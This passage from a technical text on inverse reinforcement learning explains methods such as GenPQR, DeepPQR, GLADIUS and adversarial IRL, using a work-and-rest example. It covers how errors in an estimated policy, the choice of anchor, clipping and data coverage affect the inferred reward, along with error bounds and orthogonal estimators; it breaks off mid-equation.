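Simulating the future still requires a model of the transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, avoids the need for one by using the next states in the data directly. Its method, GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), also doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of chosen features. Instead, the observer must know the average reward g(s) under an *anchor policy* μ, which is a set of weights on the actions in each state. If μ always picks resting and g is zero, this is the familiar anchor on resting.

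The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities. Call the result û(s, a).
2. Estimate the Q-function of an agent that follows μ and receives û(s, a) − g(s) as its reward.
3. In each state, subtract the average of this Q-function under μ and add g(s). The result is the estimated reward.

Since ln π already fits the policy, steps 2 and 3 only have to find the one shaping term that gives μ the required average reward.

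Step 2 uses *fitted Q-evaluation*, which is a series of regressions. It starts with a Q of zero everywhere. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, it computes the target

y = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b)

and then fits a new Q that predicts y from s and a. The new Q goes into the next round of targets. Each target uses only the next state that actually occurred, and the regression averages over them, so the observer never has to write down a transition probability.

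With the true policy in the work-and-rest example and resting as the anchor, the first round gives rewards for working of 1.39 and −0.85. These are the log-odds, which would be the rewards if the person ignored tomorrow. The second round gives the correct values, 2.51 and 0.28. The Q-values take much longer to settle. The Q of resting when fresh is −3.06 after two rounds and ends at −16.09, but the remaining change is the same for both actions, so it cancels in step 3. The rewards settle in two rounds because resting leads to a fresh morning from either state. Other problems usually need more rounds.

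The regressions can also diverge, as they do in a two-state example that Kang gives for a related method. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The observer's model forces the value of state 2 to be twice that of state 1, which is compatible with the true values of zero. But 99 per cent of the data come from state 1, and γ is 0.99. If the current estimate for state 1 is 0.01 instead of zero, the target for state 1 is 0.0198, and the regression moves the estimate close to that target because nearly all the data are there. Each round multiplies the error by about 1.94, so after ten rounds the estimate is above 7. A table with a separate entry for every state and action would not have this problem, but large state spaces require models that share information between states.

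When the classifier estimates a probability close to zero, the logarithm of that probability is large in magnitude and unstable, so the GenPQR experiments raised all probabilities below 1 per cent to about that level. This would be a poor choice for Zurcher's data if his monthly chance of replacing a low-mileage engine was far below 1 per cent.

### Learning from anchor actions only

GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, a method from *Deep PQR* (2020). DeepPQR also starts with an estimated policy, but it requires one anchor action with a known reward. It learns the Q of that action from the transitions in which the agent took it, uses the log-odds to fill in the Q of the other actions, and then trains another neural network to predict the reward. If the agent rarely takes the anchor action, DeepPQR has few transitions to learn from.

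GenPQR fits one Q-function to the transitions for all actions. This helps when the model shares information across actions. With a separate table entry for each state and action, the estimated value of always resting would still depend only on what happened after the person rested. A neural network can also learn from the transitions that followed other actions, if a state's value is similar whichever action the agent takes there.

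*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods on simulated agents whose true rewards are known. The simulations use five-dimensional continuous states, five actions, a γ of 0.9, and recorded trajectories of ten steps. Both methods received the same estimated policy, so any difference in their results comes from how they recover the reward from it. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward, averaged over 100 runs with different random seeds.

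| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The anchor action made up about 16 per cent of choices in the first two rows and 25 per cent in the last. GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor actions are scarce and nearly disappears when they are plentiful, as one would expect if the advantage comes from using the other transitions. Another test held the number of trajectories at 2,500 and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

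A third test, with 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour, added data on how well the agents fared. A separate sample, from agents with the same policy and rewards, recorded states and outcomes but not actions. The average outcome in each state supplied g(s), and the observed policy itself was the anchor policy. With 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an ordinary anchor action and 2.253 for DeepPQR. With only 100 trajectories of outcomes, the extra data made no clear difference. When the researchers supplied the true policy and the true averages, the error was still 0.097, because the Q-function still had to be estimated.

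These agents followed softmax choice, the anchor action had a reward of zero, and the observer knew γ. The tests therefore show how well the methods work with limited data when their assumptions hold.

The quality of the first stage also mattered. In a comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's error was 0.37 when behaviour cloning supplied the policy and 0.63 when adversarial inverse reinforcement learning did. The cloned policy also predicted held-out choices better. Even with the cloned policy, though, the error rose to 1.07 when the Q-function was made of decision trees instead of a neural network.

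### Fitting the policy and the reward together

*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* does not use a separate estimate of the policy. Like Hotz and Miller's method, it usually represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. It finds the most random policy whose expected discounted feature totals match those of the observed agent. The solution is a softmax policy, and the same calculation gives the weights θ.

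In each round, the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the resulting policy's feature totals, and raises the weight of any feature whose total is too low. In the example, a person who starts fresh accumulates discounted totals of 4.03 for work on fresh mornings and 1.49 for work on tired ones. With both weights at zero, the model chooses at random, and its totals are 2.75 and 2.25. The first round therefore raises the reward for working when fresh and lowers the reward for working when tired. The reward for working when tired later rises to 0.28, once the model accounts for the fresh morning the person loses by working then.

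Rawat and Rust show that matching the totals in this way is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the choices, as the nested method does. The requirements are also much the same: few enough states to enumerate, known transition probabilities and features that can express the true reward. A 2008 version predicted nearly 80 per cent of the held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. It measured randomness over whole trajectories, including the randomness of the environment, which biased it towards risky actions when transitions were uncertain. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. *Guided cost learning* (2016) extended the approach to robots with continuous movements. It uses a neural network for the reward, estimates the totals from sampled trajectories, and improves the policy only a little between updates of the reward.

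*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, replaces the feature totals with a classifier. The classifier learns to tell the observed agent's transitions from those of an artificial agent, and the artificial agent learns to make its behaviour harder to tell apart. The classifier bases its judgement on a score with a built-in shaping term:

score = reward(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

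The classifier compares the exponential of this score with the probability that the artificial agent would take the action. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the score equals ln π(a | s). Kang stresses that this is the same information Hotz and Miller get from choice probabilities. The remaining question is whether the score splits correctly into a reward and a shaping term.

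Kang proves that the method recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, training reaches the exact solution, and the available actions link the states closely enough. Random transitions are a problem because the score depends on which next state occurs, while ln π(a | s) does not. The method also requires running the artificial agent's policy in the environment or a simulator, so a fixed set of records is not enough. Training can be unstable.

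The split made a large difference in the comparison with 1,000 trajectories. The reward learned by the adversarial method had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward. GenPQR computed a reward from only the policy produced by the same training run, and that reward had a correlation of 0.72. The true reward in this test depended on the action, and the adversarial method's reward could not represent that dependence, but its policy was still accurate enough to be useful.

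GLADIUS, from *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), learns from fixed records without a separate policy estimate or a transition model. It trains one neural network to represent Q and another, ζ(s, a), to predict the soft value of the next state. The algorithm alternates between fitting ζ to the next states in the data and updating Q. The updates to Q improve its prediction of the agent's choices, with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation for the anchor action, whose reward is known. After training, the estimated reward for any action in the data is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

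The second network corrects a bias in the Bellman penalty. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. When γ is 0.9, comparing even an exactly correct Q with the single next state that occurred gives an error of 4.5 in either direction, so the average squared error is 20.25. Minimising this squared error would favour a Q-function that gave the two states more similar values. GLADIUS uses ζ to estimate the part of the error that comes from chance and subtracts it. GenPQR does not need this correction because it holds the old Q fixed while it fits the new one, so the chance component is the same for every candidate.

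Kang's proof that GLADIUS finds the right solution assumes that the networks can represent both functions, that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and that the anchor is correct. The Bellman penalty uses only transitions in which the agent took the anchor action, so GLADIUS, like DeepPQR, is weaker when that action is rare.

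## How does an error in the estimated policy affect the inferred reward?

Suppose the person who works or rests each morning rests on 20 per cent of fresh mornings, but the observer estimates 10 per cent. The observer's estimate for tired mornings is correct, as are the discount factor of 0.9 and the anchor, which gives resting a reward of 0. The inferred reward for working when fresh rises from 2.51 to 3.95. The inferred reward for working when tired also rises, from 0.28 to 0.90, even though the estimated policy for tired mornings is correct.

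### From one wrong probability to two wrong rewards

The mistake enters through a logarithm. The observer uses ln 0.1 = −2.30 for resting when fresh, where the true policy gives ln 0.2 = −1.61. The anchor turns this number into a soft value for fresh mornings:

V(fresh) = −ln 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 23.03

The true value is 16.09. Resting leads to another fresh morning, so the formula counts the error of 0.69 once for today, 0.9 times for tomorrow, 0.81 times for the day after, and so on. The sum is ten times the original error. The value of a tired morning then inherits 90 per cent of it, because a tired person who rests wakes up fresh:

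V(tired) = −ln 0.7 + 0.9 × 23.03 = 21.08

The true value is 14.84. Both values are now wrong by far more than the size of any reward in the example. But the reward formula takes the value of the current state and subtracts the discounted value of the next, so most of the error cancels:

r(fresh, work) = ln 0.9 + 23.03 − 0.9 × 21.08 = 3.95

r(tired, work) = ln 0.3 + 21.08 − 0.9 × 21.08 = 0.90

The table shows how much each part of the formula contributes to the change. The entries are rounded, so the columns add up only approximately.

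| Source of the change | Working when fresh | Working when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of working | +0.12 | 0 |
| Value of the current state | +6.93 | +6.24 |
| Discounted value of the next state | −5.61 | −5.61 |
| Inferred reward | +1.43 | +0.62 |

With this anchor, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

r(s, work) = log-odds of working in s + 0.9 × ln[π(rest | tired) / π(rest | fresh)]

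The last term is the discounted amount by which a fresh morning is worth more than a tired one. It appears in both rewards, so an error in the estimated policy for fresh mornings also affects the inferred reward for tired ones. An observer who thinks the person hardly ever rests when fresh will conclude that fresh mornings are very valuable. A tired person who works gives up a fresh morning, so the observer will also overestimate the reward for working when tired.

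The errors cancel here because a single day of rest puts the fresh and the tired person in the same position. They may not cancel when an action has permanent consequences. Suppose someone decides once whether to stay in the city or move to the coast, and then chooses each day between work and rest. The observer sets the rewards for staying and resting to 0 and again estimates the probability of resting as 0.1 instead of 0.2, but only for life on the coast. The estimated value of living there rises by 6.93, with no matching rise for the city, so the inferred reward for moving falls by 0.9 × 6.93, or 6.24. The observer would conclude that this person strongly dislikes moving, although the only error was in how often people on the coast rest.

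### Rare actions and thin records

A small error Δ in a probability p changes its logarithm by roughly Δ/p. For example, underestimating the probability of resting by 0.1 lowers its logarithm by 0.69 if the true probability is 0.2, but by only 0.15 if it is 0.7.

The inferred reward depends on the log-odds of an action, which are harder to estimate precisely when the action is rare. After n visits to a state, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the action's probability. The observer needs 400 visits to reduce this error to 0.1 if p is 0.5, and about 10,000 if p is 0.01. The standard error of the probability itself is smaller for the rare action. It is 0.01 after 100 visits, compared with 0.05 for the action with probability 0.5.

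Rewards are hard to infer for agents that rarely take worse actions, because the gap between two actions' Q-values must be estimated from how often the agent takes the worse one. When the gap is 5 in units of the noise, a softmax agent takes the worse action about once in 150 visits. When the gap is 10, it does so about once in 22,000, and a much shorter record will usually contain no instance. If the agent is fully deterministic, the size of the gap has no effect on the data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis.

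Estimating the probability of resting when fresh as 0.1 instead of 0.2 is an ordinary error in a short record. With 20 fresh mornings, there is about a one-in-five chance that the person rests at most twice, which gives an estimate of 0.1 or lower. With 200 fresh mornings, the chance of an estimate that low is below one in a thousand. Coverage matters as well as the total amount of data. The 150-day record in the previous section contained only 16 mornings on which the person rested when fresh, and both inferred rewards depend on those 16 because the anchor is on resting. Anchoring a more common action would reduce the noise, but the reward assumed for that action would also have to be correct.

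### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A cloned policy's accuracy in predicting actions is a poor guide to the reward, although researchers often judge clones by how often the most likely action is the one the agent took. For example, a clone might give working a probability of 0.99 on fresh mornings and resting a probability of 0.99 on tired ones. It predicts the same action as the true policy in each state, so both are right on about 75 per cent of mornings. But the overconfident clone implies rewards for working of 8.73 when fresh and −0.46 when tired, while the true rewards are 2.51 and 0.28, so it gets the sign wrong on tired mornings.

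A policy is *calibrated* if, for example, actions it gives a probability of 20 per cent occur 20 per cent of the time. The overconfident clone isn't calibrated. To imply the right reward, a clone's probabilities must be right in each state, not just on average. A clone that ignores the person's state and always gives working a probability of 0.533, its overall frequency, is calibrated over the whole record, but it implies that working has a reward of 0.13 in each state.

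*Log loss*, the average of −ln π̂(a | s) over the choices actually made, penalises both failures. It is 0.56 for the true policy, 0.69 for the clone that ignores the state, and 1.17 for the overconfident clone. The overconfident clone scores worst, although the clone that ignores the state predicts the person's choice correctly on only 53 per cent of mornings.

There is little experimental evidence on this point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares a cloned policy with an adversarial one, and the cloned policy led to the smaller reward error. Its log loss on held-out choices was 1.546, against 1.608 for the adversarial policy. Guessing uniformly among the five actions would score 1.609, so by this measure the adversarial policy was hardly better than guessing. Yet GenPQR derived a reward from it that tracked the true one, which would have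 been impossible with a uniform policy. This suggests that the adversarial policy ranked the actions sensibly but got the probabilities wrong. However, the experiment did not vary calibration on its own, and the two policies led to equally large errors when decision trees replaced the neural network in the second stage.

### How large can the error get?

The same work on GenPQR proves a bound on the reward error for any policy estimate and any way of computing the Q-function. It measures each error by its root mean square over the states and actions in the data, written ‖·‖. Let μ be the anchor policy, whose average reward in each state the observer knows. Then

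‖r − r̂‖ ≤ √C₁ × [‖Q-function error‖ + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × ‖ln π − ln π̂‖]

The second stage introduces the Q-function error when it evaluates the estimated policy imperfectly. The other term is the error in the log-probabilities, magnified by the same two factors as in the examples.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the same error over time, discounted by γ each period, as in V(fresh). It equals 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, the monthly discount factor used earlier for Zurcher's buses.

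C measures coverage and is the product of three constants:

- C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s). It is high when the anchor policy relies on actions that the agent seldom takes.
- C₂ compares the states that someone following μ would visit in the long run with the states in the data. It is high when the data seldom include states that such a person would often be in.
- C₃ makes a comparison in the other direction. It is high when the agent's actions often lead to states that someone following μ would seldom visit.

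With resting as the anchor, C₁ is 5, because the person rests on one fresh morning in five. C₂ is 2.1, because someone who always rests is fresh every morning, while only 47 per cent of the recorded mornings are fresh. C₃ is infinite, because someone who always rests never wakes up tired. The bound therefore puts no limit on the errors in the example that opened this section, even though those errors were finite.

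The bound does apply if the observer instead knows the plain average of the two rewards in each state. The constants are then 2.5, 1.07 and 1.07. If the observer again mistakes 0.2 for 0.1, the error in the log-probabilities is 0.22. With an exact second stage, the bound multiplies this by about 26, so it allows a reward error of up to 5.7, while the actual error is 0.38. Such a bound shows which quantities can make the reward error large, but it is a poor estimate of the error in a particular problem.

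The root mean square can also hide large errors. An error of 5 in the reward of an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data contributes only 0.5 to the root mean square. The error of 5 is the relevant one for an observer who later wants to know what would happen if the agent took that action more often.

### What the amount of data adds

A further result covers GenPQR with fitted Q-evaluation, the series of regressions described in the previous section. After K rounds on n transitions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

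‖r − r̂‖ ≤ √C₁ × [√C₄ γᴷ × (starting error) + κ(ε + ρ_Q) + √(2/p) × (1 + κ + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × ρ_π]

where κ = 1 + γ√C₄/(1 − γ).

C₄ is another coverage constant, never larger than C. It is the largest factor by which following μ from the recorded data, for any number of steps, can increase the frequency of a state-action pair. Each of the three terms inside the brackets has a separate cause.

The term with γᴷ comes from stopping the regressions early. The neural-network experiments used eight rounds with a γ of 0.9, which by this formula leaves 43 per cent of the starting error. The inferred rewards were still good, presumably because much of the remaining error was the same for all actions in a state and cancelled out.

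The term with ε and ρ_Q comes from the regressions. ε is the worst error that remains when the regression model fits a round's targets as well as it can, and it is zero if the model is a table with an entry for every state and action. ρ_Q is the error from fitting the model to limited data.

The last term comes from the policy estimate. ρ_π bounds the square root of the estimate's excess log loss, which is its log loss minus that of the true policy. Both ρ_Q and ρ_π typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves them. Every action probability must exceed p in both the true and the estimated policy.

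The factor √(2/p) converts excess log loss into error in the log-probabilities. Log loss weights each mistake by how often the action occurs, so a large mistake about a rare action adds little to it. The factor is 14 when the floor p is 0.01 and 141 when it is 0.0001. This is the part of the bound that deteriorates when behaviour is nearly deterministic. The factor is also pessimistic, because the proof uses a simple inequality between excess log loss and log-probability error. For a floor of 0.01, the exact relationship gives a factor of about 2.4 instead of 14. The size of 1/√p therefore exaggerates the average error that rare actions cause, but the observer still needs the 10,000 visits to learn the reward of a rare action itself.

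### What clipping costs

*Clipping* raises very small estimated probabilities to a fixed level, which was about 1 per cent in the GenPQR experiments. This avoids infinite logarithms but introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

Suppose the person rests on only one fresh morning in a thousand. The rewards for working are then 12.8 when fresh and 5.0 when tired. With clipping at 0.01, the observer infers 8.4 and 3.0, however long the record is. There is an 82 per cent chance that the person never rests in 200 fresh mornings, and without clipping the inferred rewards are then infinite. Clipping is therefore better for a record of 200 fresh mornings but worse for a very long one.

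Clipping doesn't make the finite-sample bound apply to this person either. With p at 0.01, the bound requires both the true and estimated probabilities to be above 0.01, and clipping changes only the estimate. The experiments do not test this case, because their simulated agents spread their choices over the actions.

### When the agent is exactly optimal

For an exactly optimal agent, the frequencies hardly matter. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied how errors in the estimated policy and transitions change the *feasible set*, which contains all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Each of these rewards, as before, combines a value term V with a penalty on actions the agent never takes. They proved that for every reward r in the true set there is a reward r̂ in the estimated set such that, for each state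 and action,

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ penalty(s, a) × m(s, a) + γ × |error in the expected V of the next state|

Here m(s, a) is 1 if the estimated policy allows action a in state s but the agent never takes it there, and 0 otherwise. Estimating a probability as 0.1 instead of 0.2 leaves m(s, a) at 0, because either probability implies that the agent sometimes takes the action, and an optimal agent takes an action only if no other is better.

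Identifying one action that the agent takes in each state is enough to make the policy part of the error zero when going from a reward in the true set to one in the estimated set. Going the other way requires identifying all the actions that the agent takes in each state. The two requirements are the same for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state. For example, if someone always works when fresh and always rests when tired, observing them once in each state reveals the whole policy.

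*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar bound for problems with a fixed end, with |π − π̂| in place of m. The two agree for deterministic policies. If an optimal agent chooses at random between equally good actions, the version with |π − π̂| can count an error in frequencies that doesn't affect the feasible set. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) return to the yes-or-no form, also for problems with a fixed end. They conclude that whether the agent takes an action matters, but the probability of taking it does not.

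Despite this tolerance, a single recording error can greatly change the reward inferred by an observer who assumes exact optimality. If a clerk writes "rest" by mistake on one morning when the person is fresh, this observer concludes that resting is as good as working when fresh and so carries no penalty. The true penalty could have been as large as the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times the maximum reward when γ is 0.9. In a long record, the same mistake would hardly change the reward inferred by an observer who assumes softmax choice, if the person often rested anyway.

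Real behaviour can have the same effect as the clerk's mistake. The person in the running example takes both actions in both states, so the record will probably contain all four state-action pairs within a week or two. An observer who assumes exact optimality then infers that both actions are equally good in both states, and the feasible set shrinks to shaped versions of the all-zero reward.

The two behavioural models have different data requirements because they allow the observer to infer different amounts from the data. Under softmax choice, the observer infers the size of each preference from how often an action is chosen, so every error in that frequency causes an error in the inferred preference. Under exact optimality, the observer learns only which actions are best. A few clean observations are enough to learn this, but no number of observations can determine the penalties.

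Frequencies matter again if the observer uses a second, less skilled agent to limit the penalties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that the penalty on an action the expert avoids is at most the second agent's known shortfall divided by the expected discounted number of times the second agent takes that action. Suppose the shortfall is 1 and the second agent visits the state once, taking the action with probability 0.1. The penalty is then at most 10, but an observer who estimates the probability at 0.05 would set the limit at 20. Watching less skilled agents narrows the set of possible rewards, but the paper proves that when shortfalls are small, the data needed in the worst case can grow in proportion to one over the probability with which those agents take their actions.

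### How much data the feasible set requires

For an exactly optimal agent, most of the data go towards learning the environment. The 2023 analysis by Metelli and colleagues assumes a simulator that the observer can query in any state, and in the main results it also assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy. With S states, A actions, H time steps and a tolerated error of ε in the reward, they prove that in the worst case every method needs a number of samples of the order of

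(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

The S in the last bracket comes from the ambiguity of the reward. To evaluate one known reward, the observer only has to estimate the average value of the next state. The feasible set contains rewards with every possible list of state values, and the estimate has to be good for all of them at once, so the observer needs the whole distribution of next states. In problems with too many states to list, the observer can replace the table of transition probabilities with a model based on features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) derives bounds for this case that depend on the number of features.

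Without a simulator, the data may omit states that matter. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives guarantees for learning from a fixed set of records. The number of records needed grows with a coverage coefficient, which compares the states in the data with the states visited by the policy on which the observer wants to test the reward. An observer who can choose what to sample can learn from fewer samples by concentrating on informative states and actions. In a simulated chain of six states with ten actions, a method that does this (Metelli and colleagues, 2021) reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

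When data are scarce, it can help to use a discount factor, γ̂, that is known to be lower than the agent's. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) bounds the true reward lost by a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. The part of this loss that comes from limited data grows with 1/(1 − γ̂)² and with the number of policies that could be optimal, which also increases with γ̂. Lowering γ̂ therefore reduces overfitting, but it adds error because the agent's true discount factor is higher.

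Their experiments on four tasks, which used cross-validation to choose γ̂, supported the existence of this trade-off. The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ̂. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the observer uses 0.95, the bound allows the added error alone to reach 80 times the maximum reward per step, while the most the agent could earn in total is 100 times that reward.

### What a bound on the set does not promise

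These guarantees mostly use the *Hausdorff distance*, which is small if every reward in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set and vice versa. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the first condition to recall and the second to precision. The first ensures that the estimated set contains a reward close to the agent's real one, and the second ensures that it contains no rewards far from all those in the true set.

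Some results bound the error in only one direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) bounds the distance from any reward in the estimated set to the nearest reward that makes the optimal policy optimal. That distance would be zero for a set containing only a constant reward, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

Even if the Hausdorff distance is zero, the observer cannot tell which member of the set is the agent's reward. An algorithm could always return a member of the set by returning the all-zero reward, which reveals nothing about the agent.

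The rule for choosing a reward from the estimated set affects how quickly the error falls as data is added. In their 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues compared several such rules on 200 randomly generated problems. When they picked a reward at random, the error fell with more data but did not easily get close to zero. It fell faster when they used a rule that favoured a large gap between the best action and the others, or a maximum-entropy fit.

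Rules that restrict the set can also make it unstable, as Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to state X or state Y. The agent takes the action that reaches X with probability 0.51 over the one that reaches it with probability 0.50. If the reward may depend only on the state, X must be worth at least as much as Y. If the observer estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, Y must be worth at least as much as X to explain the same choice. A reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y fits the true problem, and the closest reward that fits the estimated one is 0 for both. These rewards differ by 1 in each state, and that difference stays the same however small the estimation error, as long as the estimate is on the wrong side of one half. If the reward may also depend on the action, a small adjustment to the reward of the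 chosen action restores the fit.

Requiring the best action to beat the others by a fixed margin can do worse, because the estimated set of rewards may then be empty. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the whole set relates to the single reward that a particular rule selects from it.

Zhao and colleagues partly answer this question for an observer who wants to act on the inferred reward. If the estimated reward is close to the true one along a near-optimal policy and never exceeds it in any state, a policy that is good for the estimate loses little under the true reward, because no overestimated reward can make a bad action look good. Their algorithm avoids overestimates by lowering the estimate where data are scarce. However, the result only compares rewards built from the same state values and penalties, and the data give the observer no basis for choosing those.

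## Can the inference be made less sensitive to errors in the policy?

When the observer in the running example estimated the probability of resting on a fresh morning as 10 per cent instead of 20, the inferred reward for working when tired rose from 0.28 to 0.90. Another method of computing the reward gives 0.25 from the same wrong estimate. The table compares the two methods' errors in this reward when the estimated probability for fresh mornings is wrong by a large or a small amount.

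| Estimated probability of resting when fresh | Policy error | Error of the direct inversion | Error of the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.033 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.046 | −0.0003 |

Cutting the policy error to a tenth divides the inversion's error by about 13 and the other method's error by more than 100. The inversion's error is *first-order*, meaning roughly proportional to the mistake in the policy, while the other method's is *second-order*, or roughly proportional to the square of that mistake. Ignoring constants, a policy error of 0.1 causes a first-order error of 0.1 or a second-order error of 0.01. An *orthogonal estimator* has only second-order errors from mistakes in the policy. A *plug-in estimator*, which treats the estimated policy as the true one, usually has first-order errors.

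### Estimate, update, repeat

The method in the last column is Hotz and Miller's two-stage estimator. It computes the feature totals and the correction term E from the estimated policy, then fits the reward weights to the recorded choices. These two stages are the first round of *nested pseudo-likelihood*, which Aguirregabiria and Mira developed in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (2002) for problems with a finite number of states. The observer then puts the fitted weights into the softmax formula to get a new policy, and repeats both stages with it.

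Suppose the person rested on 20 per cent of the recorded fresh mornings, but the observer's classifier has smoothed this to 10 per cent. The observer computes the feature totals from the wrong figure but still fits the weights to the recorded choices. The first round gives a reward for working of 2.48 when the person is fresh and 0.25 when tired. These rewards reproduce the recorded frequencies, so the updated policy is correct, and the second round gives the true values of 2.51 and 0.28.

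In a problem this small, the observer could have used the recorded frequencies from the start. When most states have few or no visits, the update helps because, as in Rust's method, choices in one state help to estimate the policy in the others.

The method works because a slightly wrong policy hardly changes the value of a state. If an agent follows policy π, the value of state s, including the unseen influences, is

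V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)]

For a softmax agent, ln π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), so the expression in brackets equals V(s) for every action. Moving a little probability from one action to another therefore subtracts and adds equal amounts. The logarithms also change, but those changes cancel to first order because the probabilities still sum to 1. The derivative of the value with respect to the policy is therefore zero. The same argument applies on every later day, so it also holds for the future values inside Q.

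With the true rewards, a fresh morning is worth 16.09. Resting on 10 per cent of fresh mornings instead of 20 would reduce this to 15.92, and resting on 19 per cent would reduce it by only 0.0016. The direct inversion gave 23.03. It calculated the value from the logarithm of a single probability, and a logarithm has no flat point.

Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that every estimator in the sequence has the same large-sample distribution as maximum likelihood. The first round gives a version of Hotz and Miller's estimator, and further rounds approach Rust's nested fixed point estimator. Random error in the estimated policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, so its square shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible beside the noise in the recorded choices. The precision lost by using Hotz and Miller's shortcut is therefore a small-sample problem.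 In simulations based on Rust's bus model, Aguirregabiria and Mira found that extra rounds improved precision in small samples but took more computation.

The flat point exists because one agent is maximising its own value, and it generally disappears when several agents respond to one another. It also does not protect against errors in the transition probabilities, which the agent does not choose. Suppose the observer knows the policy exactly but believes that resting leads to a fresh morning with probability 0.9, when it always does. The inferred reward for working when tired is then too low by 0.11. If the observer believes the probability is 0.99, the inferred reward is too low by 0.011, so the error is first-order.

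### Learning future totals without a transition model

Errors in the estimated transitions matter most when the state includes continuous quantities such as income or market size. If there are only a few possible states, the observer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The error in a flexible model of continuous transitions shrinks more slowly and can become larger than all the other errors.

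Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, avoid modelling the transitions. They estimate the future totals directly from recorded steps, each consisting of a state and action followed by the next state and action. If h is a guess at the discounted total of a feature x, each step has a *temporal-difference error*:

x(s, a) + γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a)

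For the correct h, this error averages to zero after every state and action. Adusumilli and Eckardt give two ways to find this h. In the first, the observer writes h as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as powers and products of the state variables, and solves one set of linear equations for the weights. In the second, the observer runs a series of regressions, much like the fitted Q-evaluation in GenPQR, and can use any prediction method. These regressions use the agent's own next action instead of an anchor policy's, and the observer runs them separately for each feature and for E.

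If the chosen functions include a separate entry for every state and action, the linear method gives the same totals as counting transitions. Otherwise, even with unlimited data, its error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error those functions allow, or 20 times when γ is 0.95. Khwaja and Srivastava give this possible error as a reason to prefer their simulation method, which does not approximate the value function.

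Adusumilli and Eckardt compute E in a way that makes errors in the estimated policy have only a second-order effect on it. The computation requires the average of −ln π over the agent's next choices. They take the logarithms from the estimated policy but average them over the choices the agent actually made. For fresh mornings, the true average is 0.500. Their method gives 0.545 if the estimated probability of resting is 0.1, and 0.5007 if it is 0.19. Averaging over the estimated policy's choices instead would give 0.325 and 0.486.

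An earlier version of the paper, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), contains a short proof. The average of ln π̂ − ln π over the agent's choices is at most the logarithm of the average of π̂/π, which is ln 1 = 0. No policy therefore has a higher average log-probability than the true one, so the slope of that average is zero at the true policy. The true policy has the lowest log loss for the same reason.

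### Adjusting the equation for the weights

Errors in the estimated totals still have a first-order effect on the reward weights. Adusumilli and Eckardt remove it with a *locally robust score*, an approach that Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in general form in 2022. The score is the slope of the log-likelihood, and the observer finds the weights by setting its average to zero. If the totals are slightly wrong, the average is zero at the wrong weights. A locally robust score includes an adjustment that averages to zero when the first-stage estimates are right. When they are slightly wrong, the adjustment shifts by the same amount as the score in the opposite direction. In this case it is

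λ(s, a) × [r(s, a) + γ(Q(s′, a′) − ln π̂(a′ | s′)) − Q(s, a)]

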